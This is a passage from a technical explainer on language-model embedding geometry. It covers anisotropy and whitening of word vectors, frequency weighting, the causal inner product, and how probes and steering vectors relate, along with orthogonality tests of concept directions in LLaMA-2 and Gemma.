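The raw cosines are all close to 1 because the four words share a large offset from the origin. Centring removes the offset, but the cosines still depend almost entirely on the wide first axis. After whitening, both axes contribute equally to the cosines.

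Concept directions are differences between word vectors, so subtracting the mean doesn't change them and only dividing by the spread does. The differences (20, 0) and (20, 2) have cosine 0.995 before whitening and 0.71 after it.

To keep the model's probabilities the same, we must multiply the context vectors by Cov(γ)^(1/2). Whitening the vocabulary therefore stretches the context vectors along the axes where the words varied most, rather than whitening them too.

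Rotating the whitened vectors doesn't change their cosines, so many whitening matrices give the same cosines. W is the one that moves the centred vectors least, measured by mean squared distance.

### How researchers found the unevenness

The early evidence is dated because it comes from small models released around 2018 and 2019. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the internal vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 computed for words in sentences. If such vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between randomly chosen words would be zero. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

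Gao, He and colleagues found the same pattern in the word vectors of a translation model that used one matrix for input and output (*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, 2019). The vectors lay in a narrow cone, and nearly all the cosines between them were positive.

A few coordinates can produce most of this effect. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split each cosine into the contributions of individual coordinates. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed over 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer, the largest coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08. Removing a single coordinate from that layer almost completely changed which words looked similar. The cosines before and after the removal shared only 3% of their variance, compared with 99.8% for word2vec vectors.

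Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates rogue dimensions. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosines did not dominate the predictions, so a coordinate's contribution to the cosines was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

To fix this, they standardised the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This is whitening without finding the principal axes. It deals with rogue coordinates but leaves correlations between coordinates in place.

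### Why the word vectors bunch together

Gao and colleagues traced the cone to rare words. Each training step moves the correct word's vector towards the context vector and every other word's vector away from it. Even a word as common as "is" makes up only about 1% of their text, so nearly every word is incorrect at most steps. Training therefore pushes most words' vectors away from most context vectors and into the same region. Based on observations of early training, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) added the hypothesis that the rarest words bunch together first and cause the rest to do so.

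This account leaves out the sizes of the pushes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the pushes cancel. If the correct word has probability 0.5 and two rare words have 0.25 each, the updates are proportional to +0.5λ, −0.25λ and −0.25λ. These add up to zero, so plain gradient descent can't move the vocabulary's mean vector.

Most language models are trained with a different optimiser, Adam, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a word's frequency. If the two wrong words are 100 times rarer than the correct one, Adam makes their updates ten times larger relative to the correct word's. The three updates then sum to 0.5λ − 2.5λ − 2.5λ = −4.5λ, and the mean moves away from the context vector.

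To test this, they used the same running average for every word, a change they call Coupled Adam. In a model with 125 million parameters, the length of the mean vector fell from 82% of the average word vector's length to 3%. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, it fell from 41% to 14%. These drops are good evidence that Adam causes most of the shift. The larger models predicted text slightly better with Coupled Adam when they had plenty of training data and slightly worse when they had less.

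The shift is only part of the unevenness. In the 125-million-parameter model with Coupled Adam, the smallest singular value of the word matrix was only 1.7% of the largest. Squaring the ratio gives a spread about 3,500 times larger along the widest axis than along the narrowest. Whitening would do nothing beyond centring if word vectors were spread exactly evenly around their mean, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite a 2021 finding by Biś and colleagues that they almost are. The Coupled Adam model scored 0.83 out of 1 on a standard measure of evenness, so a vocabulary can look fairly even by that measure and still change a great deal under whitening.

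Current models also have unevenly spread vocabularies. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports that the Qwen 2.5 models have the most even spread of those tested, but the widest tenth of their axes still accounts for 27% of the spread. These figures include the mean vector, so part of the imbalance may come from the shift that all tokens share.

That shift changes neither the covariance nor the model's exact probabilities, but it can change the probabilities a computer calculates with limited precision. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 14.2%, but rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers it to 9.1%. Such errors are more likely when logits are large, and a shared shift can make them all large. Subtracting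 the mean unembedding vector after every training step made small models much less likely to fail at high learning rates.

### Which words should count?

In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed evening out word vectors by subtracting their mean and deleting the top few principal components. Researchers have to choose how many components to delete, and any concept that lies along the deleted axes is lost. The dot product after deletion also gives some nonzero vectors zero length, so it isn't an inner product on the original space. Whitening is another way to even out the vectors, and it keeps every direction. In 2021, Su and colleagues whitened sentence vectors and found that the similarities between them agreed better with human ratings.

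All these methods need a mean and a covariance, which depend on the weight given to each word. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) object to the usual practice of weighting all words equally. "The" makes up about 6% of English text and is more than a million times as common as "isotropy". Equal weighting treats words as if they were drawn at random from the vocabulary, which gives words such as "skookum", "rubato" and "thrasyvoulos", whereas drawing from running text gives words such as "the", "of" and "were".

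They whitened GloVe's word vectors with each kind of weight, used the whitened vectors to represent sentences, and compared the similarities between sentences with human ratings. A higher score means closer agreement.

| Treatment | Equal weights | Frequency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 45.2 | 52.3 |
| Whitening | 52.2 | 66.9 |

The untreated vectors scored 46.2, and Mu and Viswanath's method scored 54.3. The contrast was sharper for word2vec, where whitening with equal weights lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.0, while whitening with frequency weights raised it to 66.5.

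Su and colleagues' success with whitening is weak support for weighting words equally. Sentence vectors come from real text, where common words appear more often, so whitening them automatically weights words by frequency. When Yokoi and colleagues cancelled this weighting in BERT, the score after whitening fell from 64.9 to 60.5.

To see the effect of weighting all tokens equally, suppose that 90% of the tokens in a vocabulary are rare fragments, which together make up 5% of the text, and the other 10% are ordinary words. Both groups have the same mean. Words have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and fragments have the reverse.

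| Weights | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Cosine of (1, 1) and (1, −1) after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.49 | 3.61 | 0.76 |
| By frequency | 3.81 | 0.30 | −0.86 |

When all tokens are weighted equally, the fragments largely determine the covariance, so whitening shrinks the axis along which fragments differ and enlarges the one along which words differ. Weighting tokens by frequency instead makes whitening shrink the word axis and enlarge the fragment axis. Two directions that looked similar under equal weighting then look almost opposed.

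Weights that improve sentence similarity may not be the best ones for concept directions. Frequency weights help with sentences because they remove more of what common words share, which plays down words like "the". Park and colleagues chose equal weights to keep correlations between concepts in ordinary text out of the inner product. Yokoi and colleagues tested mainly older word vectors, and Acharya and colleagues list frequency weighting among the variations that might change their own results on current models.

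### Bias tests before and after whitening

The choice of geometry can change a study's conclusions. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines to measure social bias, for instance by checking whether European-American names are closer than African-American names to pleasant words. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten such tests on seven older models, before and after whitening.

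After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 were from tests of racial bias. In one of these tests, GloVe's effect fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Other associations appeared only after whitening. GPT-2's raw vectors linked pleasant words with weapons rather than musical instruments, with an effect of −0.87, and whitening changed the effect to 1.05, in the expected direction.

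There is good reason to prefer the whitened result for GPT-2. Its raw vectors had an average cosine of 0.997, and whitening raised their correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. The case is weaker for word2vec, whose average cosine was only 0.06. Whitening changed three of its ten bias results, but it made little difference to its three similarity scores and lowered two of them. RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.95, yet only one of its bias results changed, so the average cosine is a poor predictor of how much a particular test result will change.

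The average cosine is also weak evidence of whether a space needs whitening or just centring, because it mostly reflects the shared offset, which centring alone removes. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both the original and the whitened results, and warn against taking the lost effects as evidence that the models are less biased.

### Lengths after whitening

Whitening also changes what a vector's length measures, because each axis then contributes an average of 1 to the squared length, whatever it contributed before. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effect in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The 95 widest of its 768 axes accounted for 66% of the average squared length of its image vectors before whitening and 12% afterwards. In LLaMA-2-7B's whitened vocabulary, the 95 widest of the 4,096 axes must account for 2.3%.

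In six image encoders, pictures with long whitened vectors were usually unusual. The whitened vector's length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the distance to the picture's nearest neighbours, while the raw vector's length had a negative correlation with that distance. This pattern may not hold for words, but the arithmetic about the axes does.

The meaning of a word vector's length also depends on the whitening weights and the training optimiser. Among GloVe's 500 most common words, Yokoi and colleagues found that rarer words had longer vectors after whitening with frequency weights, but not with equal weights. In one of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, the correlation between a word's frequency and the length of its raw vector was −0.66 with ordinary Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam.

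### Small variances and numerical stability

The condition number of a covariance matrix is its largest variance divided by its smallest. In many current models, this number is roughly 10⁴ to 10⁵, so whitening stretches the narrowest axis about 100 to 316 times as much as the widest.

This stretching magnifies small errors. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 along the widest axis and 0.01 along the narrowest, so the covariance matrix has a condition number of 10⁴. A concept direction should be (1, 0), but we estimate it as (1, 0.01) from a few word pairs. The error is only one standard deviation along the narrow axis, and before whitening the estimate is about half a degree off. After whitening, it becomes (1, 1), which is 45 degrees off. With a condition number of 10⁵, the same error would put the whitened estimate 72 degrees off.

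The usual safeguard is to add a small number ε to every variance before inverting. Ono and colleagues use ε = 0.001. If the variances run from 1 down to 0.00001, this reduces the stretch of the narrowest axis from a factor of 316 to about 31. Axes with variances far below ε then keep nearly the same proportions to one another as before whitening. Ono and colleagues don't report how other values of ε would affect their bias results.

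Adding ε also makes the inner product depend on the coordinates again. Doubling all the unembedding vectors and halving all the context vectors leaves every probability unchanged. But it quadruples the variances, so the same ε has a smaller effect and the cosines between concept directions can change.

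## How does one concept direction yield both a probe and a steering vector?

A concept's unembedding direction comes from pairs of words. To steer a model, we need a direction in the other space, the one that contains the context vectors. Park and colleagues define this embedding direction through pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Call their context vectors λ₀ and λ₁. The pair qualifies for male⇒female, or in general for a concept W, if

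$$P(W=1\mid\lambda_1)>P(W=1\mid\lambda_0)\quad\text{and}\quad P(Z\mid W,\lambda_1)=P(Z\mid W,\lambda_0)$$

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. In words, the second context makes a female word more likely and doesn't affect how likely a word of either sex is to be French. The embedding direction λ̄_W is a vector such that λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of it for every qualifying pair.

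In the four-word model, the text "Long live the" has λ·u = −1 and λ·v = −3, which gives the female words a combined probability of 27%. A text with λ·u = 0 and λ·v = −3 raises this to 50%. After either text, "roi" gets 4.7% of the male words' probability, and "reine" gets 4.7% of the female words' probability. The two texts are therefore a qualifying pair.

### Why the other concepts stay where they are

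The two properties that steering requires follow from this definition:

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0\quad\text{and}\quad\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

To prove this for sex and language, suppose that the next word is "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine". If the word is male, the log-odds that it is French are the log-odds of "roi" over "king", which equal αλ·γ̄_Z for some positive α. These log-odds are the same after both contexts in a qualifying pair, so their difference, α(λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z, is zero. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" must rise from λ₀ to λ₁, so (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_W is positive. Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W, λ̄_W·γ̄_Z is zero and λ̄_W·γ̄_W is positive.

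The converse needs more concepts. Suppose W has d − 1 separable partners whose directions, together with γ̄_W, span the space. Any vector whose product with each partner's direction is zero must then lie on a single line, and the condition λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 determines which way it points along that line. In LLaMA-2-7B, this takes 4,095 partners. They must be separable from W but not necessarily from one another, so the requirement is weaker than the one the inverse-covariance formula needs. With fewer partners, displacements in many directions satisfy both conditions.

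The effect of steering follows at once. If we add cλ̄_W to any context vector λ, then

$$(\lambda+c\bar\lambda_W)\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_Z,\qquad(\lambda+c\bar\lambda_W)\cdot\bar\gamma_W=\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W+c\,\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W$$

The log-odds of "roi" over "king" don't change, and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise in proportion to c. This guarantee covers only the odds within such pairs, so the probabilities of other words can still change.

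### A function and a displacement

A probe turns a context vector λ into a number, while a steering vector turns it into another context vector. The unembedding direction γ̄_W acts as a probe, and its output is λ·γ̄_W.

In two dimensions, we can draw a probe as contour lines, each joining the context vectors with the same reading. For u = (1, 0), the male⇒female contours are vertical. For v = (1, 1), the English⇒French contours run diagonally, along (1, −1). To change the sex and keep the language, we must move along an English⇒French contour. Moving along u, which is perpendicular to the male⇒female contours, crosses the English⇒French contours and so changes the language reading too.

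The right steering vector for a concept therefore depends on the probes for other concepts, and γ̄_W alone doesn't determine it. An inner product supplies the missing information through what mathematicians call the Riesz map. This map turns a word direction γ̄ into the function "take the inner product with γ̄", which for any word vector γ gives

$$\bar\gamma^\top M\gamma=(M\bar\gamma)\cdot\gamma$$

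Each context vector is also a function of this kind, because it assigns a logit to every word vector. The map therefore converts the word direction γ̄ into the context displacement Mγ̄. Under the dot product, M is the identity matrix and the displacement is the same list of numbers as the probe.

Park and colleagues' unification theorem states that if M is a causal inner product and every concept has enough separable partners, Mγ̄_W is the embedding direction of W. We have already seen that Mγ̄_W has the two properties, and the converse above shows that no other direction does. With the inverse-covariance estimate, the recipe is

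$$\bar\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$$

If we replace every γ by Aγ, the recipe also changes the steering vector from λ̄_W to A⁻ᵀλ̄_W, which is how a displacement of context vectors should change. If we whiten the vocabulary and change the context vectors to match, the probe and the steering vector both become Cov(γ)^(−1/2)γ̄_W.

In the four-word model, the inverse covariance gave Mu = (4, −4) and Mv = (0, 4). The change in a pair's log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with u or v:

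| Vector added to λ | Change for "queen" over "king" | Change for "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Mu = (4, −4) | 4 | 0 |
| v = (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Mv = (0, 4) | 0 | 4 |

A quarter of Mu has the same effect on sex as u, but its length is 1.41, while u has length 1. Adding the probe is the shortest way to raise its reading by a given amount, so it would be the best choice if ordinary length measured side effects. Park and colleagues, in their later work on dual steering, instead measure side effects by the change in output probabilities.

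Researchers often skip the conversion. Yao and colleagues give the example of a 2024 study by Bhalla and colleagues, which added both probes and steering vectors to a model's activations and compared their directions using cosine similarity.

### Probing LLaMA-2 with word pairs

Park and colleagues tested the probe on French and Spanish text. They estimated the direction for French⇒Spanish from 35 word pairs, such as "année" and "año", and took its dot product with the context vectors of 218 French and 214 Spanish Wikipedia passages, which weren't translations of each other. As predicted, the dot products were mostly negative for French and mostly positive for Spanish. The direction for male⇒female didn't separate the two languages.

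This shows that one can build a working probe without any labelled texts. It is weak evidence for the theory, however, because the reading has a plain meaning. The direction is proportional to the average difference within the word pairs, so by the softmax identity

$$\lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\gamma(y_i(1))-\gamma(y_i(0))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{P(y_i(1)\mid x)}{P(y_i(0)\mid x)}$$

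The probe measures how much more likely the Spanish words are than their French counterparts, averaged over the list. Any competent model would assign "año" a higher probability than "année" in a Spanish article, whether or not the 35 differences were parallel. The test doesn't depend on the inner product either, which only changes the scale of the probe's values.

Word pairs also avoid the correlations that a fitted probe picks up from its training texts, since a pair such as French "roi" and Spanish "rey" differs in language but not in sex. Park and colleagues call the unembedding direction an ideal probe for this reason. A fitted probe may still predict better on texts like those it was trained on, because those correlations are useful there.

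### Steering fifteen contexts

Park and colleagues computed the steering vectors from word pairs using their recipe. They asked ChatGPT-4 for text openings that "king" should follow, such as "Arthur was a legendary" and "He sat on the throne, the", and kept the 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2-7B's top prediction for the next word. They then added αλ̄ to each context vector, increasing the strength α from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

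*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* measures how steering vectors change two probability ratios, female to male word and capitalised to lowercase word. The male⇒female vector raised the first ratio and barely changed the second. The capitalisation vector raised the second and barely changed the first, while the French⇒Spanish vector left both nearly constant. The paper repeats the test with all 27 of its concepts.

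Testing a thousand contexts instead of fifteen would have given the same shifts, because the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is αλ̄·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which doesn't contain the original context vector. Using the same few words in all the plots is a more serious limit than the small number of contexts. With the recipe for λ̄, the change in log-odds is also α times the inner product of a concept direction with a word difference, so the experiment is another test of orthogonality under the estimated inner product.

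The text does affect which words come out on top. Park and colleagues list the five most likely words for three of the contexts:

| Context | First at α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

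"Em" is the start of words such as "emperor". In the third context, "queen" never ranks higher than second. Park and colleagues point out that the leading words still reflect the concept. At a given strength, steering adds one fixed amount to the logit of "queen" and another to that of "woman", so which of them ranks higher depends on the text. As the strength grows, these amounts matter more, and eventually the same word would rank first after every text.

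The lists also show two signs of imperfect control. After "Long live the", the unsteered model ranks "Queen" above "queen", but the order reverses from α = 0.2 onwards. Steering the sex has therefore changed the odds of capitalisation for the female pair, which should stay constant under the theorem. The plots don't show this because they track only "King" and "king". In the third context, "her" ranks fourth before any steering, probably as the beginning of "hereditary". It then rises to first place, presumably because the same token is also a female pronoun.

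All of this happens at the last layer. Adding αλ̄ there shifts the logits by the same 32,000 numbers, whatever the text. Park and colleagues say they don't address the activations of intermediate layers, where most researchers steer and where later layers process the displacement further.

### An older rule from brain imaging

Neuroscientists had already encountered the difference between reading a signal and producing it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

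In Haufe and colleagues' simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which is a probe with weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, though the second sensor records none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter. The corresponding pattern, (1, 0), shows how the recordings change when the signal changes.

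To convert a filter w into a pattern, they multiply it by the covariance matrix of the data. If the signal and the heartbeat are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the columns of a matrix W are d independent filters, the patterns are the columns of W⁻ᵀ. Each pattern has dot product 1 with its own filter and 0 with all the others. Embedding and unembedding directions are related in the same way. In the four-word model, the filters u and v give the patterns (1, −1) and (0, 1), which point in the same directions as Mu and Mv.

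For a single probe, the two rules can give different steering vectors. Haufe and colleagues' rule gives Cov(λ)γ̄_W, calculated from a sample of texts, whereas Park and colleagues' gives Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, calculated from the vocabulary. The product of the first vector with γ̄_Z is the covariance of the two probes' readings over the sample. If the French texts are mostly about men, adding this vector to make the output more female will also make it more English. Park and colleagues' rule avoids the effect of correlations in the texts but can be affected by correlations in the vocabulary. Applying Haufe and colleagues' rule to several probes together removes the effect of correlations among those probes, but not of correlations with concepts left out of the set.

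The distinction also matters inside the network. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions in the hidden states of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The series ran from a probe adjusted for the covariance within each class of texts to the plain difference between the classes' mean vectors, which Haufe and colleagues' rule produces from the optimal probe. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

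The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference for sentiment, but had only 21–64% of its effect for truthfulness. These results support converting a probe before steering with it, but they do not show that the inverse covariance of the vocabulary is the right way to convert it, because Sadeghi and Becker worked with the ordinary geometry of the hidden states.

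Linear maps fitted to neutral text can also carry directions from one model to another. A steering vector goes through the map from the first model to the second, while a probe goes through the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. The steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

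An unconverted probe can still steer well, because its inner product with itself is always positive. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), the difference between two unembedding vectors detected and controlled whether Gemma 2-2B-it wrapped its JSON output in code fences. Adding this difference in the later layers removed the fences on all 32 arithmetic questions and left the answers correct, though such easy questions would reveal few side effects.

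A direction that detected made-up places and people had a cosine of only 0.12 with one that made the model refuse to answer. This is limited evidence of a gap between probing and steering, because the two directions came from different word lists and may represent different concepts. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine doesn't predict how steerable a behaviour is.

### How far apart can the two vectors be?

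Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study the same pair of vectors in a general model of a network's inner layers. Each feature i has a representation vector aᵢ, and the activations are the sum of these vectors, each scaled by its feature's strength. A probe bᵢ reads the feature back accurately if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j. The representation vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. For example, "cat" and "happy" can have overlapping representations as long as the probe for each is orthogonal to the representation of the other.

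They prove that a feature's two vectors can be almost orthogonal. Take a large set of unit vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another, set two of them, p and q, aside, and let

$$a_i=c_i+3p,\qquad b_i=c_i+3q$$

where cᵢ is a different one of the remaining vectors for each feature. Then bᵢ·aᵢ is about 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ about 0, so the probes work. But each vector has length √10, so the cosine between a feature's representation and its probe is only about 0.1. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, although their features are unrelated. Replacing 3 with a larger number makes both effects more extreme.

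Garg and colleagues don't claim that trained models look like this construction. They also prove that it depends on long vectors. A feature's two vectors must have an inner product close to 1, so if both have lengths close to 1, they must point in nearly the same direction.

The construction works even when there are far more features than dimensions. If at most k of m features are present at once, roughly k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read them all, and Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need nearly that many. Nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. So representing features as directions is a weaker property than being able to read them with linear probes.

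The result helps with a practical question about sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a model's activations into features. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations, and researchers have disagreed about which set gives the feature's true direction. On Garg and colleagues' account, the detection weights are a probe and the rebuilding weights are a representation vector, and there is no reason for them to match.

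A small cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe is compatible with the unification theorem, because the cosine is computed with the dot product and the theorem uses the causal inner product. If there are at most d features and the probes read them without error, there is always an inner product that converts every representation vector into its probe. With more than d features, the probes can't all be exact, and such an inner product may not exist.

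## Are independent concepts orthogonal in LLaMA and Gemma?

The recipe for steering vectors works only if the inverse-covariance inner product makes separable concepts at least nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2-7B by comparing the directions of their 27 concepts. They scaled each direction to length 1, so that the inner product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, and plotted the absolute values of these cosines as a 27-by-27 heatmap.

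The heatmap contains 351 pairs of concepts, and most of the values are close to zero. The larger values form two blocks, one for the ten concepts involving verbs, such as "accept" to "accepts" and "begin" to "beginner", and one for the four language pairs. English⇒French overlaps with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but is nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish. Some of the overlap in both blocks is expected, because two vector differences that share a word have a component in common.

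### Which pairs should be orthogonal?

The two blocks don't count against the theory, because the concepts within each block aren't separable from one another.

Park and colleagues didn't list in advance which of the 351 pairs they considered separable, so readers have to work this out themselves. Capitalisation should be orthogonal to almost everything, because the words in nearly every other list exist with and without a capital letter, as "accept" and "accepts" do. But the definition requires nothing of country⇒capital and the past tense, since "Vienna" has no past tense, so a value near zero for that pair doesn't count for or against the hypothesis. On a strict reading, the same is true of roughly 110 of the 300 pairs outside the two blocks, those that combine a verb concept with one for nouns, adjectives or pronouns.

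The main exception that Park and colleagues discuss is capitalisation, which overlaps noticeably with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. They suggest this may be because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, whereas German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns.

Language and capitalisation can vary independently, as "King", "king", "Roi" and "roi" show, so these three overlaps are real exceptions to the predicted orthogonality. But the cause may be the word lists rather than the inner product. Park and colleagues give "April" and "avril" as their example for English⇒French, and "ami" and "Freund" for French⇒German, and both pairs change the capitalisation along with the language.

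Suppose, for example, that the true directions for a change of language, ℓ, and for capitalisation, c, are orthogonal and equally long. If every word pair changes language and half also change capitalisation, the average difference is ℓ + ½c, and its cosine with c is 0.5/√1.25 ≈ 0.45. The heatmap would then show a large value for two concepts that are exactly orthogonal.

The signs of the overlaps would help test this explanation. French⇒German adds capital letters, so its inner product with lower⇒upper should be positive. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish remove them, so their inner products with lower⇒upper should be negative. The heatmap shows only absolute values, so it doesn't include the signs needed for this test.

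### What noise does to the angles

The heatmap has no confidence intervals, though some of the directions come from very few word pairs, with four for pronoun⇒possessive and five for adding "un-" to an adjective.

Noise in these estimates tends to favour the hypothesis, because it makes directions look more orthogonal than they are. Suppose that each word difference is the concept's true direction plus a random remainder twice as long, and that the remainders are orthogonal to one another and to the true directions. Averaging n differences leaves a remainder whose squared length is 4/n times that of the true direction. For two concepts W and Z with n_W and n_Z pairs, this gives

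$$\cos_{\text{estimated}}=\frac{\cos_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{(1+4/n_W)(1+4/n_Z)}}$$

A true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.26 between the pronoun and "un-" concepts, but as 0.47 between noun plurals (63 pairs) and the past tense (47 pairs). A low cosine is therefore weaker evidence of orthogonality for concepts with few pairs.

The heatmap also lacks a chance baseline. Lee and colleagues note that later work weakened the evidence for orthogonality, since even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions.

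### The dot product in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues made a second heatmap of the same LLaMA-2-7B directions with the ordinary dot product. To their surprise, most of the separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it too, so most of the right angles in this model don't depend on the inverse covariance.

One of the two main differences between the heatmaps involves frequent⇒infrequent. Under the dot product, it overlaps with many concepts that are separable from it, and the inverse covariance makes these overlaps much smaller. One possible reason is that word frequency accounts for a lot of the variance in the vocabulary. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 along a frequency axis and 1 along another axis. Let frequent⇒infrequent be (3, 0), and let a second concept be (1, 1) because its second words happen to be rarer than its first, as "beginner" is rarer than "begin". Their cosine is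 0.71. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which lowers the cosine to 0.32.

The other difference is an increase. English⇒French has low dot products with the other language pairs, but the inverse covariance gives it high inner products with the two that include French. Park and colleagues also count this as an improvement. It fits the intuition that related concepts should have related directions, but the definition doesn't require that, so by the definition alone only the change to frequent⇒infrequent is an improvement.

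Jiang and colleagues also used ordinary cosines on the 27 word lists in LLaMA-2 and found that different concepts were almost orthogonal. They averaged the cosines between individual word differences, whereas Park and colleagues compared average directions, so their result is more sensitive to noise. In the example above, their method is equivalent to setting both n_W and n_Z to 1, and a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.1.

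If the dot product were a causal inner product in LLaMA-2, a concept's word direction would also be its steering direction. Jiang and colleagues have some evidence on this from the Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. In one pair, a table won't fit through a doorway because it is too "wide" or too "narrow". The researchers compared differences between context vectors with differences between word vectors, and found an average cosine of 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for the rest. When they compared the sentence pairs with the 27 concepts, the closest matches were sensible but not strong. The table example matched small⇒big with a cosine of 0.31. These low values don't rule out a causal inner product, because changing "wide" to "narrow" changes more about a sentence than one concept. But they are far below the near-perfect alignment in the researchers'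 simulations.

### Why does the dot product work so well there?

Park and colleagues guess that LLaMA-2's initialisation, or some implicit regularising effect of training, left its vocabulary vectors spread roughly equally in every direction. If so, whitening would have little to correct.

Nguyen and Leng provide some independent support for the equal spread. The singular values of the centred word matrix measure the spread along each principal axis, and they found these values tightly clustered in the chat versions of LLaMA-2-7B and 13B. They give this as the reason whitening hardly changed their own concept directions. However, their plot leaves out the top and bottom 1% of the values, which in the 7B model is about 41 axes at each end, and whitening changes these axes most. Their result also doesn't explain where the equal spread comes from. The bias of gradient descent that Jiang and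 colleagues propose is another possible source of the right angles.

### Gemma-2B

The dot product worked much worse in Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google's first Gemma series. Park and colleagues report that the model's heatmap under the dot product doesn't reflect the concepts' meanings, while separable concepts are still nearly orthogonal under the inverse covariance. This is the best evidence in their paper that the choice of inner product matters in practice.

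Their suggested reason, again a guess, is that the origin of Gemma's space may be meaningful in a way that LLaMA-2's isn't, because Gemma ties its embeddings. This can't be the whole explanation, because moving the origin doesn't change concept directions. Tying could still matter by changing how the vectors spread out, since they also have to serve as inputs to the first layer. But Gemma-2B differs from LLaMA-2-7B in other ways, including a vocabulary about eight times as large. Training two versions of one model, with and without tying, would be a better test.

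Gemma's angles are less arbitrary than LLaMA-2's because Gemma ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, yet they are less meaningful under the dot product. This counts slightly against the hope that training will determine the geometry.

### Newer models

Lee and colleagues warn that evidence for linear representations in one model doesn't guarantee them in another, which may have a different architecture or training data. Researchers have since applied the inverse-covariance inner product to several newer models, though not always to study the same question.

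| Model | Concepts | Metric | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 27 | Absolute inverse-covariance cosine | Most pairs near zero; blocks for verbs and languages |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Same 27 | Absolute ordinary cosine | Most pairs near zero; frequent⇒infrequent overlaps with many |
| LLaMA-2 | Same 27 | Average ordinary cosine of single word differences | Different concepts almost orthogonal |
| Gemma-2B | Same 27 | Absolute inverse-covariance cosine | Separable concepts nearly orthogonal |
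| Gemma-2B | Same 27 | Absolute ordinary cosine | No clear relation to meaning |
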